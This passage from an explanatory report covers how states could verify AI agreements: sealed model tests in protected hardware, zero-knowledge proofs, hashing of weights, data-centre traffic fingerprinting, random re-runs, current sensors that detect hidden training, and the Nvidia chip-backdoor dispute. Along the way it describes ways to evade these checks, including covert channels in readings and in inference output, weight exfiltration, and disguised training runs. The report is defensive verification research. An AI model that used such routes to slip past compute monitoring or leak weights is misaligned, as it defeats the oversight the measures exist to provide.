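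The tool slows the model because it has to copy activations at each layer. Normally, an AI chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each word fragment. With the tool, the main processor must send the instructions one at a time, and the system encrypts this traffic between the two chips. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and protection. The tool caused most of the nearly fivefold slowdown, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could avoid some of this slowdown.

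The trial ran on a platform from Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing and published the results. The trial measured the method's overhead, but because it used a public model, it didn't test whether a company would trust the method with secret weights.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

With zero-knowledge proofs, an inspector could rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The company first commits to its weights by publishing a hash of them. When the inspector sends a question, the company runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the chips' manufacturer.

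To make such a proof, the company records the intermediate steps of the calculation and encodes the record so that a single wrong step affects much of the encoding. The inspector can then check a few random places in the encoding instead of repeating the calculation. The company also mixes random numbers into the record so that those places don't reveal the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind protect the company's secrets but not the inspector's, because the company runs the model itself and so sees the question. It can't change the committed weights in response, but it could train its next model on the question. If the question contains classified facts about a weapon, the company learns those too.

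These proofs are also slow to produce. Researchers have extended them from image-recognition networks to large language models, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. If the slowdown were a thousandfold, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours, and a test of 1,000 such answers would take about 116 days on the same machines. The inspector could shorten the test by asking for proofs of only a few randomly chosen answers.

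In October, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that there is another limit, which faster computers wouldn't remove. It concerns claims whose truth depends on a source outside the calculation, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment, which cryptographers call an oracle. For example, a company might claim that its AI has designed a drug molecule that passes certain laboratory tests, but want to keep the molecule's structure secret.

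The proof uses an imaginary table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. Every cell contains a random 0 (pass) or 1 (fail). With $m$ tests, the table has $2^m$ rows, and each row has a $2^{-m}$ chance of being all zeros. With 20 tests, the table has about a million rows, and there is a 37% chance that no row is all zeros.

An honest company that knows an all-zero row follows some procedure to convince the inspector. A cheating company can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros and follow the same procedure. The messages look the same in both cases, so the inspector can catch the cheat only by looking up that row in the real table. The inspector must then know which row it is, which is the secret. Any procedure that reliably catches cheats must therefore sometimes reveal an honest company's secret.

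This remains true even if the inspector spends much longer on checking than the original calculation took. It also applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It doesn't rule out proofs that a model gave a particular answer, because running a model is an ordinary calculation. Some checks involving outside judgement may still keep secrets safe, but no method can do so in all of them.

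Chiesa and colleagues also proved that digital signatures solve the problem. If the laboratory signs each result, the company can prove, without revealing the molecule, that the laboratory signed a pass for every test. In an AI inspection, experts might judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon, and sign their verdicts. The company could then prove to a rival state, without showing it the answers, that all the verdicts were favourable. But the experts would still see the answers, and both states would have to trust them to keep the answers secret and judge them honestly.

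### When a rival made the chip

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which made the protected chips in the two OpenMined trials, are all American. If the United States wants to test a Chinese model on such chips, China may suspect that an American agency can read the chips' memory. If the test takes place in China, the United States may fear that Chinese engineers will break into the chips and fake the result. The hardware protects against a dishonest cloud provider, but in this case the manufacturer and the operator may each be working for a hostile state.

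Gloria Z points out that anyone with a chip's secret key, or the power to certify new keys, could sign an attestation for software that no chip had run. A state with physical access could also extract keys by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, which Gloria Z considers relatively easy in a treaty setting. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. A frontier model that can break into computers or help design weapons may be closer to a state secret.

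One reply is to avoid relying on complicated chips for security. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that separates the powerful chips that do the computing from very simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what gets out. For example, two states could each build a device and place it on the only cable leaving the test machine. A result would get out only if both devices allowed it, so a transmitter hidden in the powerful chips could not use the cable to leak data.

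The reasoning is the same as for the warhead detector with a 1970s processor. The design still needs guards and inspections to make sure nobody adds another cable or a radio, but nobody has to examine the inside of a modern chip.

Engineers could also make the security parts of chips easier to inspect. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects with public designs. A public design lets both states look for deliberate weaknesses, but neither can easily confirm that the factory followed it.

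Harack proposes a neutral data centre, an extremely secure site that both states oversee. The inspected state would first do its work on its own machines, with hardware that records hashes of the data and results. Later, it would take the data to the neutral centre, where a computer would check it against the hashes, run the inspector's secret tests, and release only the result.

Neither state would have to accept chips that the other had chosen alone. Suppose they bought 100 chips for the centre, and each state picked 25 at random to take apart. If someone had tampered with five of the 100, there would be a 2.8% chance that neither state picked any of them. But if examiners recognised a tampered chip only one time in five, they would have about a 41% chance of finding any tampering.

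A testing centre would need only 32 chips like the H100 to hold a trillion-weight model with some memory to spare. The chips would cost just under $1 million, at an assumed $30,000 each. Guards, purpose-built devices and two sets of security inspections would probably cost far more. Such a centre is still only a proposal, part of the five-year effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind.

The inspected state would also take a serious risk by bringing its weights to a site that its rival helped build, because the rival could copy the model if it got past the protections even once. The states could reduce this risk by destroying the memory after each test and never letting the machines leave the building. For its most sensitive models, a state might still prefer to accept limits on what it could build or use.

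### Testing the right model

An inspector learns nothing useful from a sealed test if the company loads the wrong model. The company could submit a harmless version and sell a more dangerous one, and the inspector couldn't tell the difference because the weights are secret.

Hashes can link the tested model to the one the public uses. The protected machine computes a hash of the weights it tests and includes it in the signed result. If the company's public service also runs in protected hardware, it can produce an attestation with the hash of the weights it is using. If the two hashes match, the public service is running the model that passed the test.

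*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results, so that users can check that the model they are using passed. Its prototype ran on protected ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Testing cost 2.2 times as much as on unprotected processors and 21.7 times as much as on AI chips. Protected AI chips are much more efficient, but the amount that protection slows them varies. Tinfoil (2026) found that on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, protection increased the delay between successive pieces of an answer by about 1% to over 100%. The increase was largest when a chip was handling few requests at once.

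A company would have this cost for every answer it sold, not just during the test. Some companies may accept it for commercial reasons. According to Gloria Z, Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use protected hardware to assure customers that nobody can read their requests. An inspector could use the attestations from that hardware without seeing what customers write.

The hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. A company that wants to hide its model's design might hash the weights without recording how they fit together. Two very different models could then have the same hash. If the company computed the hash before compressing the weights, the hash wouldn't show what the compression had changed. The hash has to cover filters and standing instructions too, because a model that passed with a filter switched on may be dangerous without it. Gloria Z cites an audit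 of WhatsApp's system in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed the danger of leaving such settings out of the attestation.

Every update to a model changes its hash, so the inspector would have to retest the model. This needn't take long if both sides have already approved the test program and only the weights have changed. But each retest would give the company another chance to learn about the secret questions, especially if it could see the scores. The inspector would need a large supply of questions and a limit on how often the company could submit new versions.

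Hashes could also link a model to its training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests hardware that could prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. In the example of States A and B, inspectors could check that the final weights of a declared training run have the same hash as the model they tested. This would make it harder for State A to declare one run and submit a model from another.

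A public registry works less well for models that a company uses only internally, because there are no customers to check the hashes. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack would have had this problem. The company could give inspectors attestations from its internal machines, but each covers only one protected area. Gloria Z notes that the same machine could run a different model, without monitoring, in a second area. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for everything the company's chips were doing.

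## Monitoring chips without reading the work

A sealed test examines one model for a few hours. Accounting for a whole data centre means checking thousands of chips day and night for as long as an agreement lasts, and nearly all their work is private, from unpublished training methods to customers' messages. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways, which they call layers, to check that work without simply handing it to the inspectors.

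Inspectors need to establish that the chips did the jobs that the operator (the company or state running the data centre) declared, that those jobs followed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no large groups of hidden chips. In principle, each layer could cover all four.

Baker and colleagues have in mind activities that occupy thousands of top-end chips for several months. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in the agreement between States A and B, barely counts, because 3,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 could finish it in a little over three months.

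### Six layers of monitoring

One layer uses the AI chips themselves. Secure boot, which many chips already have, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip record each job and sign a certificate showing which code and data produced which result. A protected program could then check the certificates and give inspectors only the outcome of the check. This layer gives the most complete view, because with the others, inspectors have to infer from outside what a chip is doing.

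But the chips' security isn't good enough yet. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing for inspectors would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

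Chips could also be designed to block forbidden jobs. This would prevent violations as well as reveal them, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism might be able to switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that any such action should require approval from several parties.

Two layers use separate devices rather than modifying the AI chips. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and a secured computer compares it with what the declared jobs should have sent. If the equipment works as agreed, inspectors learn only whether the two match. Engineers can fit some taps to existing data centres, but the fastest connections often sit in the same package as the chips, so tapping all of them would require redesigning the hardware. The taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator supplies the keys.

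Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists further open questions about taps inside a cluster, including whether the light in a fibre is still strong enough after a device splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a pilot that covers only inference.

Sensors outside the chips can measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals instead. A computer uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips did and checks whether the declared jobs account for it. These readings reveal much less about a job than its data does, but they are also less precise. Keeping the margin of error small might require a separate sensor for nearly every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. Sensors also can't establish that a declaration is true, so Baker and colleagues pair them with random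 re-runs of the declared work.

The remaining three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially check some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them. Finally, each state's intelligence services could look for violations without the other's cooperation.

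Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon after an agreement, and intelligence services already operate. An agreed list of questions would limit what employees reveal in interviews, but not what spies collect. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for the first Gemini models, but a government that wanted to cheat could use a much smaller and more closely watched group.

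Baker and colleagues want several layers at once because a cheat can choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching false declarations, a 90% chance of catching hidden work on known chips and a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. A rational cheat would build the secret data centre, so the regime's effective detection rate is 30%. Another layer that finds half of all secret sites, independently of the others, would raise this to 65%.

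Layers also protect one another. Someone who tampers with a chip or a sensor usually needs help, and the helpers might talk.

The six layers are not fully independent, though. A government that is good at keeping its staff quiet weakens all three human layers at once. Taps and sensors may both depend on the same secured computers to analyse what they collect, so one flaw in those computers could disable both. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress, so monitoring would at first depend mostly on the human layers.

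### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed putting taps where there are far fewer cables, at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. Whatever the chips produce has to leave by that route if anyone elsewhere is to use it, as long as guards and inspections make sure there is no other way out. The process has five steps:

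1. A device on the cable intercepts all traffic in both directions. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary reference numbers, and sends the packets on at fixed times.
2. A processor computes a hash of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and both sides note when each one arrives.
3. The operator stores the original data, with a record of which jobs produced it.
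4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data to a sealed facility, where machines repeat the declared jobs.
5. If the repeated jobs produce data with the same hash, the operator's declaration explains that piece of traffic.

As in a sealed test, the hashes stop the operator from changing its records afterwards, and the inspector can't read the records from them. Short messages need extra care because the inspector could guess them and check the guesses against the hashes, just as a company could with known test questions. Chatbots often send their answers in fragments of a word or less, so Cankaya and colleagues advise hashing longer stretches of text.

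As with warhead detectors, neither state would trust a device built around the other's processor. In this design, each state relies only on its own processors and uses a fibre splitter to monitor what the other state's processors send. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter has no electronics where something could be hidden, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

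For example, the inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends, and the operator computes the same hashes from its own data. If the processor adds anything, the two versions differ. The hashes then pass through the operator's device, which resends them on its own schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. Another splitter lets the inspector check that this device passed on every hash unchanged.

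The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the packets, and if one state chose these numbers, it could hide a message in them. So each state commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the device combines the two. If A commits to 0110 and B to 1010, the device writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the two numbers is unpredictable.

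Storing the data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 word fragments a second. In a year it would send out about 1,260 petabytes, enough to fill 45,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every fragment travels separately with about 200 bytes of packaging.

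Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues have only a simulation, written in Python, that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They expect to reach that speed with reprogrammable chips, and calculate that one costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. The team thinks a small demonstration would take a few engineers a few months.

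In a separate bench test for Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, engineers tried to hash everything on a 400-gigabit link with an ordinary 32-core server. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of the minimum size, 64 bytes. A full link can carry almost 600 million of these a second. A regime that covered 10,000 links would need 10,000 such servers, so Amodo Design concludes that some plans will probably need specialised chips.

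Even a working device would check only what leaves the building, so it wouldn't directly reveal a hidden training run whose results stay inside. The most serious gap is in the answers a model sends to customers. Running the same model twice on the same question can give slightly different answers, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and someone could hide information in them. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 megabits a second could get out this way. At that worst-case rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in less than three days.

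Making re-runs exact would close this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that software can reproduce a model's answers bit for bit, even on a different type of Nvidia chip, if the operator kept the right details of the original run. Operators don't have to slow their models down to allow this. Training is harder to reproduce, because exactness has to hold across every piece of software that thousands of chips use together, and a single update can break it.

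### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors don't need to check every job. Suppose A declares 100,000 job segments in a month, each a short stretch of training or a batch of answers, and 300 of these declarations are false. B selects 1% of the segments at random, and machines in a sealed facility re-run them. Each false declaration has a 99% chance of escaping selection, so the chance that B catches at least one is

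$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The other 99,000 or so segments stay closed. The sealed machines open about 1,000, but B's inspectors don't read even those.

This result depends on A committing to its records before B chooses, which is the purpose of the hashes, and on A being unable to predict the choice. A must also produce whatever B selects. Under the rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, an operator that can't supply the matching data fails the check outright.

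The calculation also assumes that a re-run exposes every false declaration it covers. If B re-runs a share $s$ of the segments, a re-run recognises a false declaration with probability $r$, and there are $n$ false declarations, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-sr)^{n}$$

If re-runs recognise only one false declaration in five, B's chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 45%. The chance also falls if A makes fewer false declarations. With 30 false declarations and perfect recognition, it is 26%. If A made 30 every month for a year, it would rise to 97%.

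If faults or software quirks make one honest re-run in 1,000 fail, B can expect one false alarm a month alongside three real ones. A state that treats every mismatch as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse will deter nobody. *A system overview* therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, with A disclosing more at each stage until they can tell whether the cause was a fault or deception.

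Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But 0.1% of the records covers more computing at a larger data centre, so a state with very large sites could hide more work at the same risk of being caught.

Re-running 1% of the work of 10,000 chips would keep 100 similar chips busy. In *A system overview*, each state repeats the work on its own machines, and a result is released only if the outputs match. This doubles the number of chips needed to 200. At $30,000 each, they would cost $6 million, or 2% of the price of the chips they check. The same paper expresses the hope that the whole system will cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

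Random re-runs miss any work that A never declared, which is a large gap. To find that work, B needs an independent measure of how heavily the chips have been used.

### Measuring a chip's current

The power a chip draws rises and falls with the work it does, and training produces a different pattern from answering questions. Researchers have used such signals to train classifiers, programs that sort jobs into types. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training in cloud data centres whose customers weren't trying to hide anything.

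Two studies in 2026 tested monitoring against operators who were trying to disguise their work. According to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from the chips' own activity readings. Both classifiers still caught most attempts at disguise, but detection fell as low as 43% for one kind of disguise that the classifier hadn't been trained on.

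Classification is also too coarse for most agreements. It may distinguish training from inference, but not permitted training from forbidden training, so Baker and colleagues treat it only as a supplement to the six layers.

In November 2026, Kimpson recorded the declared work and had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than training the program to recognize forbidden work. With this approach, inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of disguising it.

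The equipment was simple. Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current without touching the wire, around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. A digital oscilloscope recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours. In some runs the chip was idle or answering questions, which counted as declared work. In the others it was training a model, either openly or disguised in one of five ways.

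The program divided the recordings into five-second windows and compared 25 features of each with those of the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under every kind of disguise tested. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings also used to develop the method, but then ran the program continuously on recordings from a separate day. It detected all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

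That false-alarm rate comes from a test in which the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson calculates that the true rate while a chip is being used to answer questions could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. A large hidden run should set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only those that occur together, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

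The model was also tiny, with 168 million weights, and the declared work was all of one simple kind. A commercial data centre runs many models for many customers, so inspectors would need recordings of every kind of job. None of the disguises was adapted in response to the detector, but a state would adapt its own.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something A hadn't declared. The program reacted just as strongly to artificial test calculations that weren't AI work as to hidden training. After an alarm, A would have to explain the job, and might have to reveal private work unrelated to the agreement.

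The method depends above all on the recordings of declared work, which serve the same purpose as the template in a warhead test. If inspectors forget to record one kind of job, the program usually raises an alarm whenever that job runs, so they will notice the omission. A recording that someone has corrupted is worse, because the program can then miss hidden training. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the program regularly with training runs of their own. Spreading them out matters because the program, when it used recordings from a single session, wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

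### What A and B could combine

B wants to know whether A has declared every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. B can't find this out with any single method, but the table shows how it could use several, each for a different part of the check.

| What B needs to establish | What could establish it | What B would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Declared runs happened as A says | Traffic hashes and random re-runs | Hashes, their arrival times, and a match or mismatch |
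| Small jobs don't add up to a large run | Software in the sealed facility that traces weights from one job to the next | Yes or no |
| Known chips did nothing else | A count of the chips, current sensors, and the total of declared work | Alarms and each site's overall activity |
| A has no hidden sites | Chip sales records, satellites, staff and spies | Whatever these sources find |

Small jobs need a separate test because a re-run only shows that a declaration is true. If A splits a large run into a thousand jobs and describes each one accurately, every re-run will match. The software would have to check whether the weights at the end of one job are the weights at the start of another, and add up the computing used by the linked jobs. In the earlier example, an inspector who glanced at such a job recognised it one time in twenty. A program that can read everything in the sealed facility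 should do much better, without showing B any of A's code.

Hidden work on known chips is the hardest thing in the table to measure accurately enough. Suppose A has a site with 100,000 chips, and B's sensors can measure total activity to within 10%. A could use the equivalent of 10,000 chips without B noticing, and would exceed the limit in 29 days. If the margin were 1%, the same run would take more than nine months. But if A had ten such sites and could spread the run across all of them, it could again take 29 days.

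Kimpson cites earlier work with Baker and Graham, which found that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computing when inspectors can also re-run the declared jobs. Inspectors then know how much power those jobs should have used, which they would otherwise have to guess.

If everything worked as intended, B would never see A's code, weights, training data or customers' messages. But besides learning whether A had kept its promise, B would learn how many chips each site has, when they are busy and roughly how much data they send out. It would also see A's list of declared runs, though A could limit that to the fact that each run passed the threshold. B would learn less if a computer on site analysed the current and passed on only alarms instead of the readings.

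In December 2026, B could count chips, interview staff and read electricity meters if A agreed. The traffic device exists only as a design and a simulation, the current monitor has worked on one chip, and exact re-runs are much closer to being ready for inference than for training. Until these methods are ready, B has to accept more doubt or ask to see more. Once they are ready, A will have B's equipment wired into its data centres and a year's worth of its most private data in storage, both of which would attract spies.

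## Monitoring equipment and stored records as security risks

Monitoring equipment can harm a data centre even if every inspector is honest. Someone may tamper with a device at the factory or on its way to the site, or take it over later through a software update, without the knowledge of the state that supplied it.

### What a compromised device could do

Suppose a network device sends inspectors one status reading a minute, and the last digit of each reading is normally noise. A spy who controls the device's software could use that digit to carry a message. Each digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so the spy could send roughly 600 bytes a day. At that rate, a page of notes on a training method would take five days to send, and a two-terabyte model would take about nine million years. Rounding off the last digit would close this channel, but the spy could then hide the message in the exact timing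 of each reading.

A device can also interrupt work if the data has to pass through it. The traffic fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose could do this, unlike a fibre splitter, because it would sit on a data centre's only cable to the outside world. The two states would have to agree on what happens when it breaks. A would want traffic to continue, because otherwise a fault or an attack could take the whole site offline. B would want traffic to stop, because otherwise A could break the device on purpose and send whatever it liked. They might let traffic continue for an hour while staff fit a spare, but A could still send a lot of data in that time.

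Functions built into the chips could do more damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for small security blocks that each hold an allowance of computing, count it down and stop working when it runs out. Whoever issues the allowances could shut the chips down by refusing to issue more. Another design puts a guard processor between each AI chip and the outside world. That processor is easier to protect than thousands of small blocks but is also a single point of failure.

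### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China has accused an American company of selling it chips with such functions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" and hand over supporting documents. It mentioned American lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its notice gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

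Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and shouldn't have them. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. He said it was different from software for finding a lost phone because the phone's owner can choose whether to use that software.

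China can't easily check this denial. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an H100 has 80 billion transistors, while each of the proposed security blocks would need fewer than 40,000. A hidden switch of that size would use less than one two-millionth of the chip's transistors. The H100 also has counters that record its calculations, memory use, network traffic and power, which engineers use for debugging. These counters already hold some of the information a spy would want, so the owner's safety depends on who can read them.

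Members of Congress had in fact called for tracking exported chips when they introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July, listed several ways to check where the chips were. Auditors could visit the buyer's site, or an American company that kept control of the chips could certify that none were missing. The chips could also answer signals from a trusted server, which is the only one of these methods that requires the chip itself to do anything.

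Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, an answer that fast would rule out mainland China. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can seem closer only if someone extracts its secret key and answers from another machine. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated location checks like this on H100 chips.

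In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association has also warned that rushed security features could damage global trust in American chips. The H20 dispute suggests that this warning is sound, since China objected before any such requirement had become law.

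The proposed Act has changed several times. An August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required location checks on exported chips within a year of becoming law. An amendment by Congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) would have the government first study which methods could reliably detect diverted chips. In December 2026, the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December, it was not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

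Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said at the end of November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for American government audits. This is consistent with Nvidia's denial, because software that customers know about isn't a backdoor and tracking a chip doesn't shut it down. But the software is no longer like the phone software in Reber's comparison, because these customers can't choose whether to use it.

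This shows why one state's assurance about its own chips won't satisfy another state, though it doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden switch. Under export controls, the seller's government decides what the chip must do, and the buyer can only accept it or go elsewhere. If A and B had an agreement, however, each state could insist on examining the equipment before accepting it.

### Making the equipment easier to trust

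A public design helps both states look for weaknesses, but it also helps a cheating state learn what the device can't detect. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives an example from 1979, when U.S. officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites, which could have helped it hide violations of the new SALT II missile treaty. An open design is therefore safest for a device that still works when the other side knows everything about its design, such as one whose security depends only on secret keys or random choices.

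Since the factory may not have followed the design, A would also want to take some devices apart. Suppose B supplies 100 devices and A picks 30 at random. A would almost certainly pick at least one rigged device if there were ten, but would have a 70% chance of missing it if there were only one. This matters because a spy may need only one device in the right place, whereas a state that wants to falsify its records usually has to rig many.

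A can reduce this risk by also choosing at random where each device goes. If five of the 100 devices go into A's most sensitive halls, a rigged device has a 5% chance of ending up there. Random choice doesn't help if someone changes the remaining devices afterwards. Any software update would need the same checks as the original device, so it is safer to give a simple sensor fixed software and replace the whole unit when the software needs changing.

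A one-way data link can protect devices against remote commands. It has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light detector at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. Readings can leave the data centre, but nobody can use that fibre to reprogram a sensor or tell it to shut something down. The link doesn't stop a rigged sensor from hiding secrets in its readings, so A also has to limit the size and timing of the readings. It also can't carry B's choice of which jobs to re-run into the data centre. Someone would have to bring the list by hand, or the states would need a separate inbound link that accepts only a list of job numbers.

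### Keeping chip locations secret

An inventory of chips and their addresses can also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that known locations could help states enforce an agreement, and some enforcement methods are themselves attacks. Vaynman considers this kind of exposure unavoidable when inspectors need the same information that creates the danger. The extra harm is small for a site that satellites can already see, but much greater for a small military data hall that the other state hasn't found.

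In a study from an Oxford research group, Harack and colleagues assume that rules may eventually have to cover even the secret computing of armed forces and intelligence agencies, so they look for monitoring that is compatible with secrecy. In principle, their recording hardware and neutral data centre would allow A to have a site monitored without telling B where it is. A would install the monitoring devices itself, then take the stored records to the neutral centre, where B could choose which ones to check.

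Carrying the records by hand matters because a network connection's route and delays could reveal where the site is. A would also have to make sure that the devices contained no hidden transmitter or satellite navigation receiver. But the main problem is that B's inspectors, if they can't visit the hall, can't check that the devices are connected to all the chips or that there isn't another cable. A hidden site therefore needs devices that would reveal tampering when A returned them, though even those couldn't detect chips that A never connected.

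As a compromise between disclosing every address and disclosing none, A could give B a separate hash of each site's address, adding a long random number to each address before hashing to prevent guessing. Each year B would choose a few hashes, and A would have to reveal those sites and admit inspectors. With 50 sites and five visits a year, B would know at most 25 addresses after five years. A couldn't swap a suspicious site for an innocent one after B had chosen, but it could have left the suspicious site off the list.

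### Protecting the records

Random re-runs require A to store its original data until B has finished checking. The data can stay in A's data centre, in a locked store that both states have sealed, so B won't have a copy if the agreement collapses. Neither state can open the store without leaving signs for the other to find. A could also encrypt the data with a key that combines one secret number from each state, so a thief would need both numbers to read it.

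A seal only shows that someone has opened the store. It can't stop A from destroying evidence and blaming a fire, so the agreement would have to treat missing records as a failed check or require a second sealed copy elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. That is a sensible standard for catching a cheat, who will face consequences later, but it gives less protection against theft, because A can't recover a secret by detecting its theft.

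Deleting records sooner limits how much a thief can take. If A's data centre produces about the same amount of data every month, keeping it for 30 days instead of a year cuts the stored data by more than 90%. But if a whistleblower comes forward after six months, the evidence will be gone. B could keep the hashes for years, since they take up little space and reveal almost nothing, but a hash is useful only if somebody still has the original data. The storage period therefore has to be long enough for B to notice a problem and raise it, and there has to be a way to stop disputed records from being deleted.

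Storing every site's records in one archive can reduce the average number of sites exposed while making a single theft much worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 20 sites has a 1% chance a year of having its records stolen. On average, 0.2 sites a year will lose their records. If a better-protected central archive has a 0.5% chance a year of a break-in, the average falls to 0.1, but one break-in exposes all 20 sites. States that fear a disaster more than frequent smaller losses may prefer separate stores. A central archive would also attract more determined thieves.

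A's raw data could stay at its sites while a central body kept only the findings, but those findings could still help an attacker. A saboteur who read that a site's monitoring had failed for three days would know where monitoring was weak, and anyone who stole a list of unresolved disputes would learn what B suspected. The body would need to delete technical details once the parties had settled a dispute, and store the remaining findings separately from the sites' addresses.

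### What honest reports reveal

B can learn A's secrets without stealing anything, by studying the reports that A has agreed to send. The number of possible messages limits how much information they can contain. If a report can take $N$ different values and A sends it $k$ times, the series carries at most

$$k\log_2 N$$

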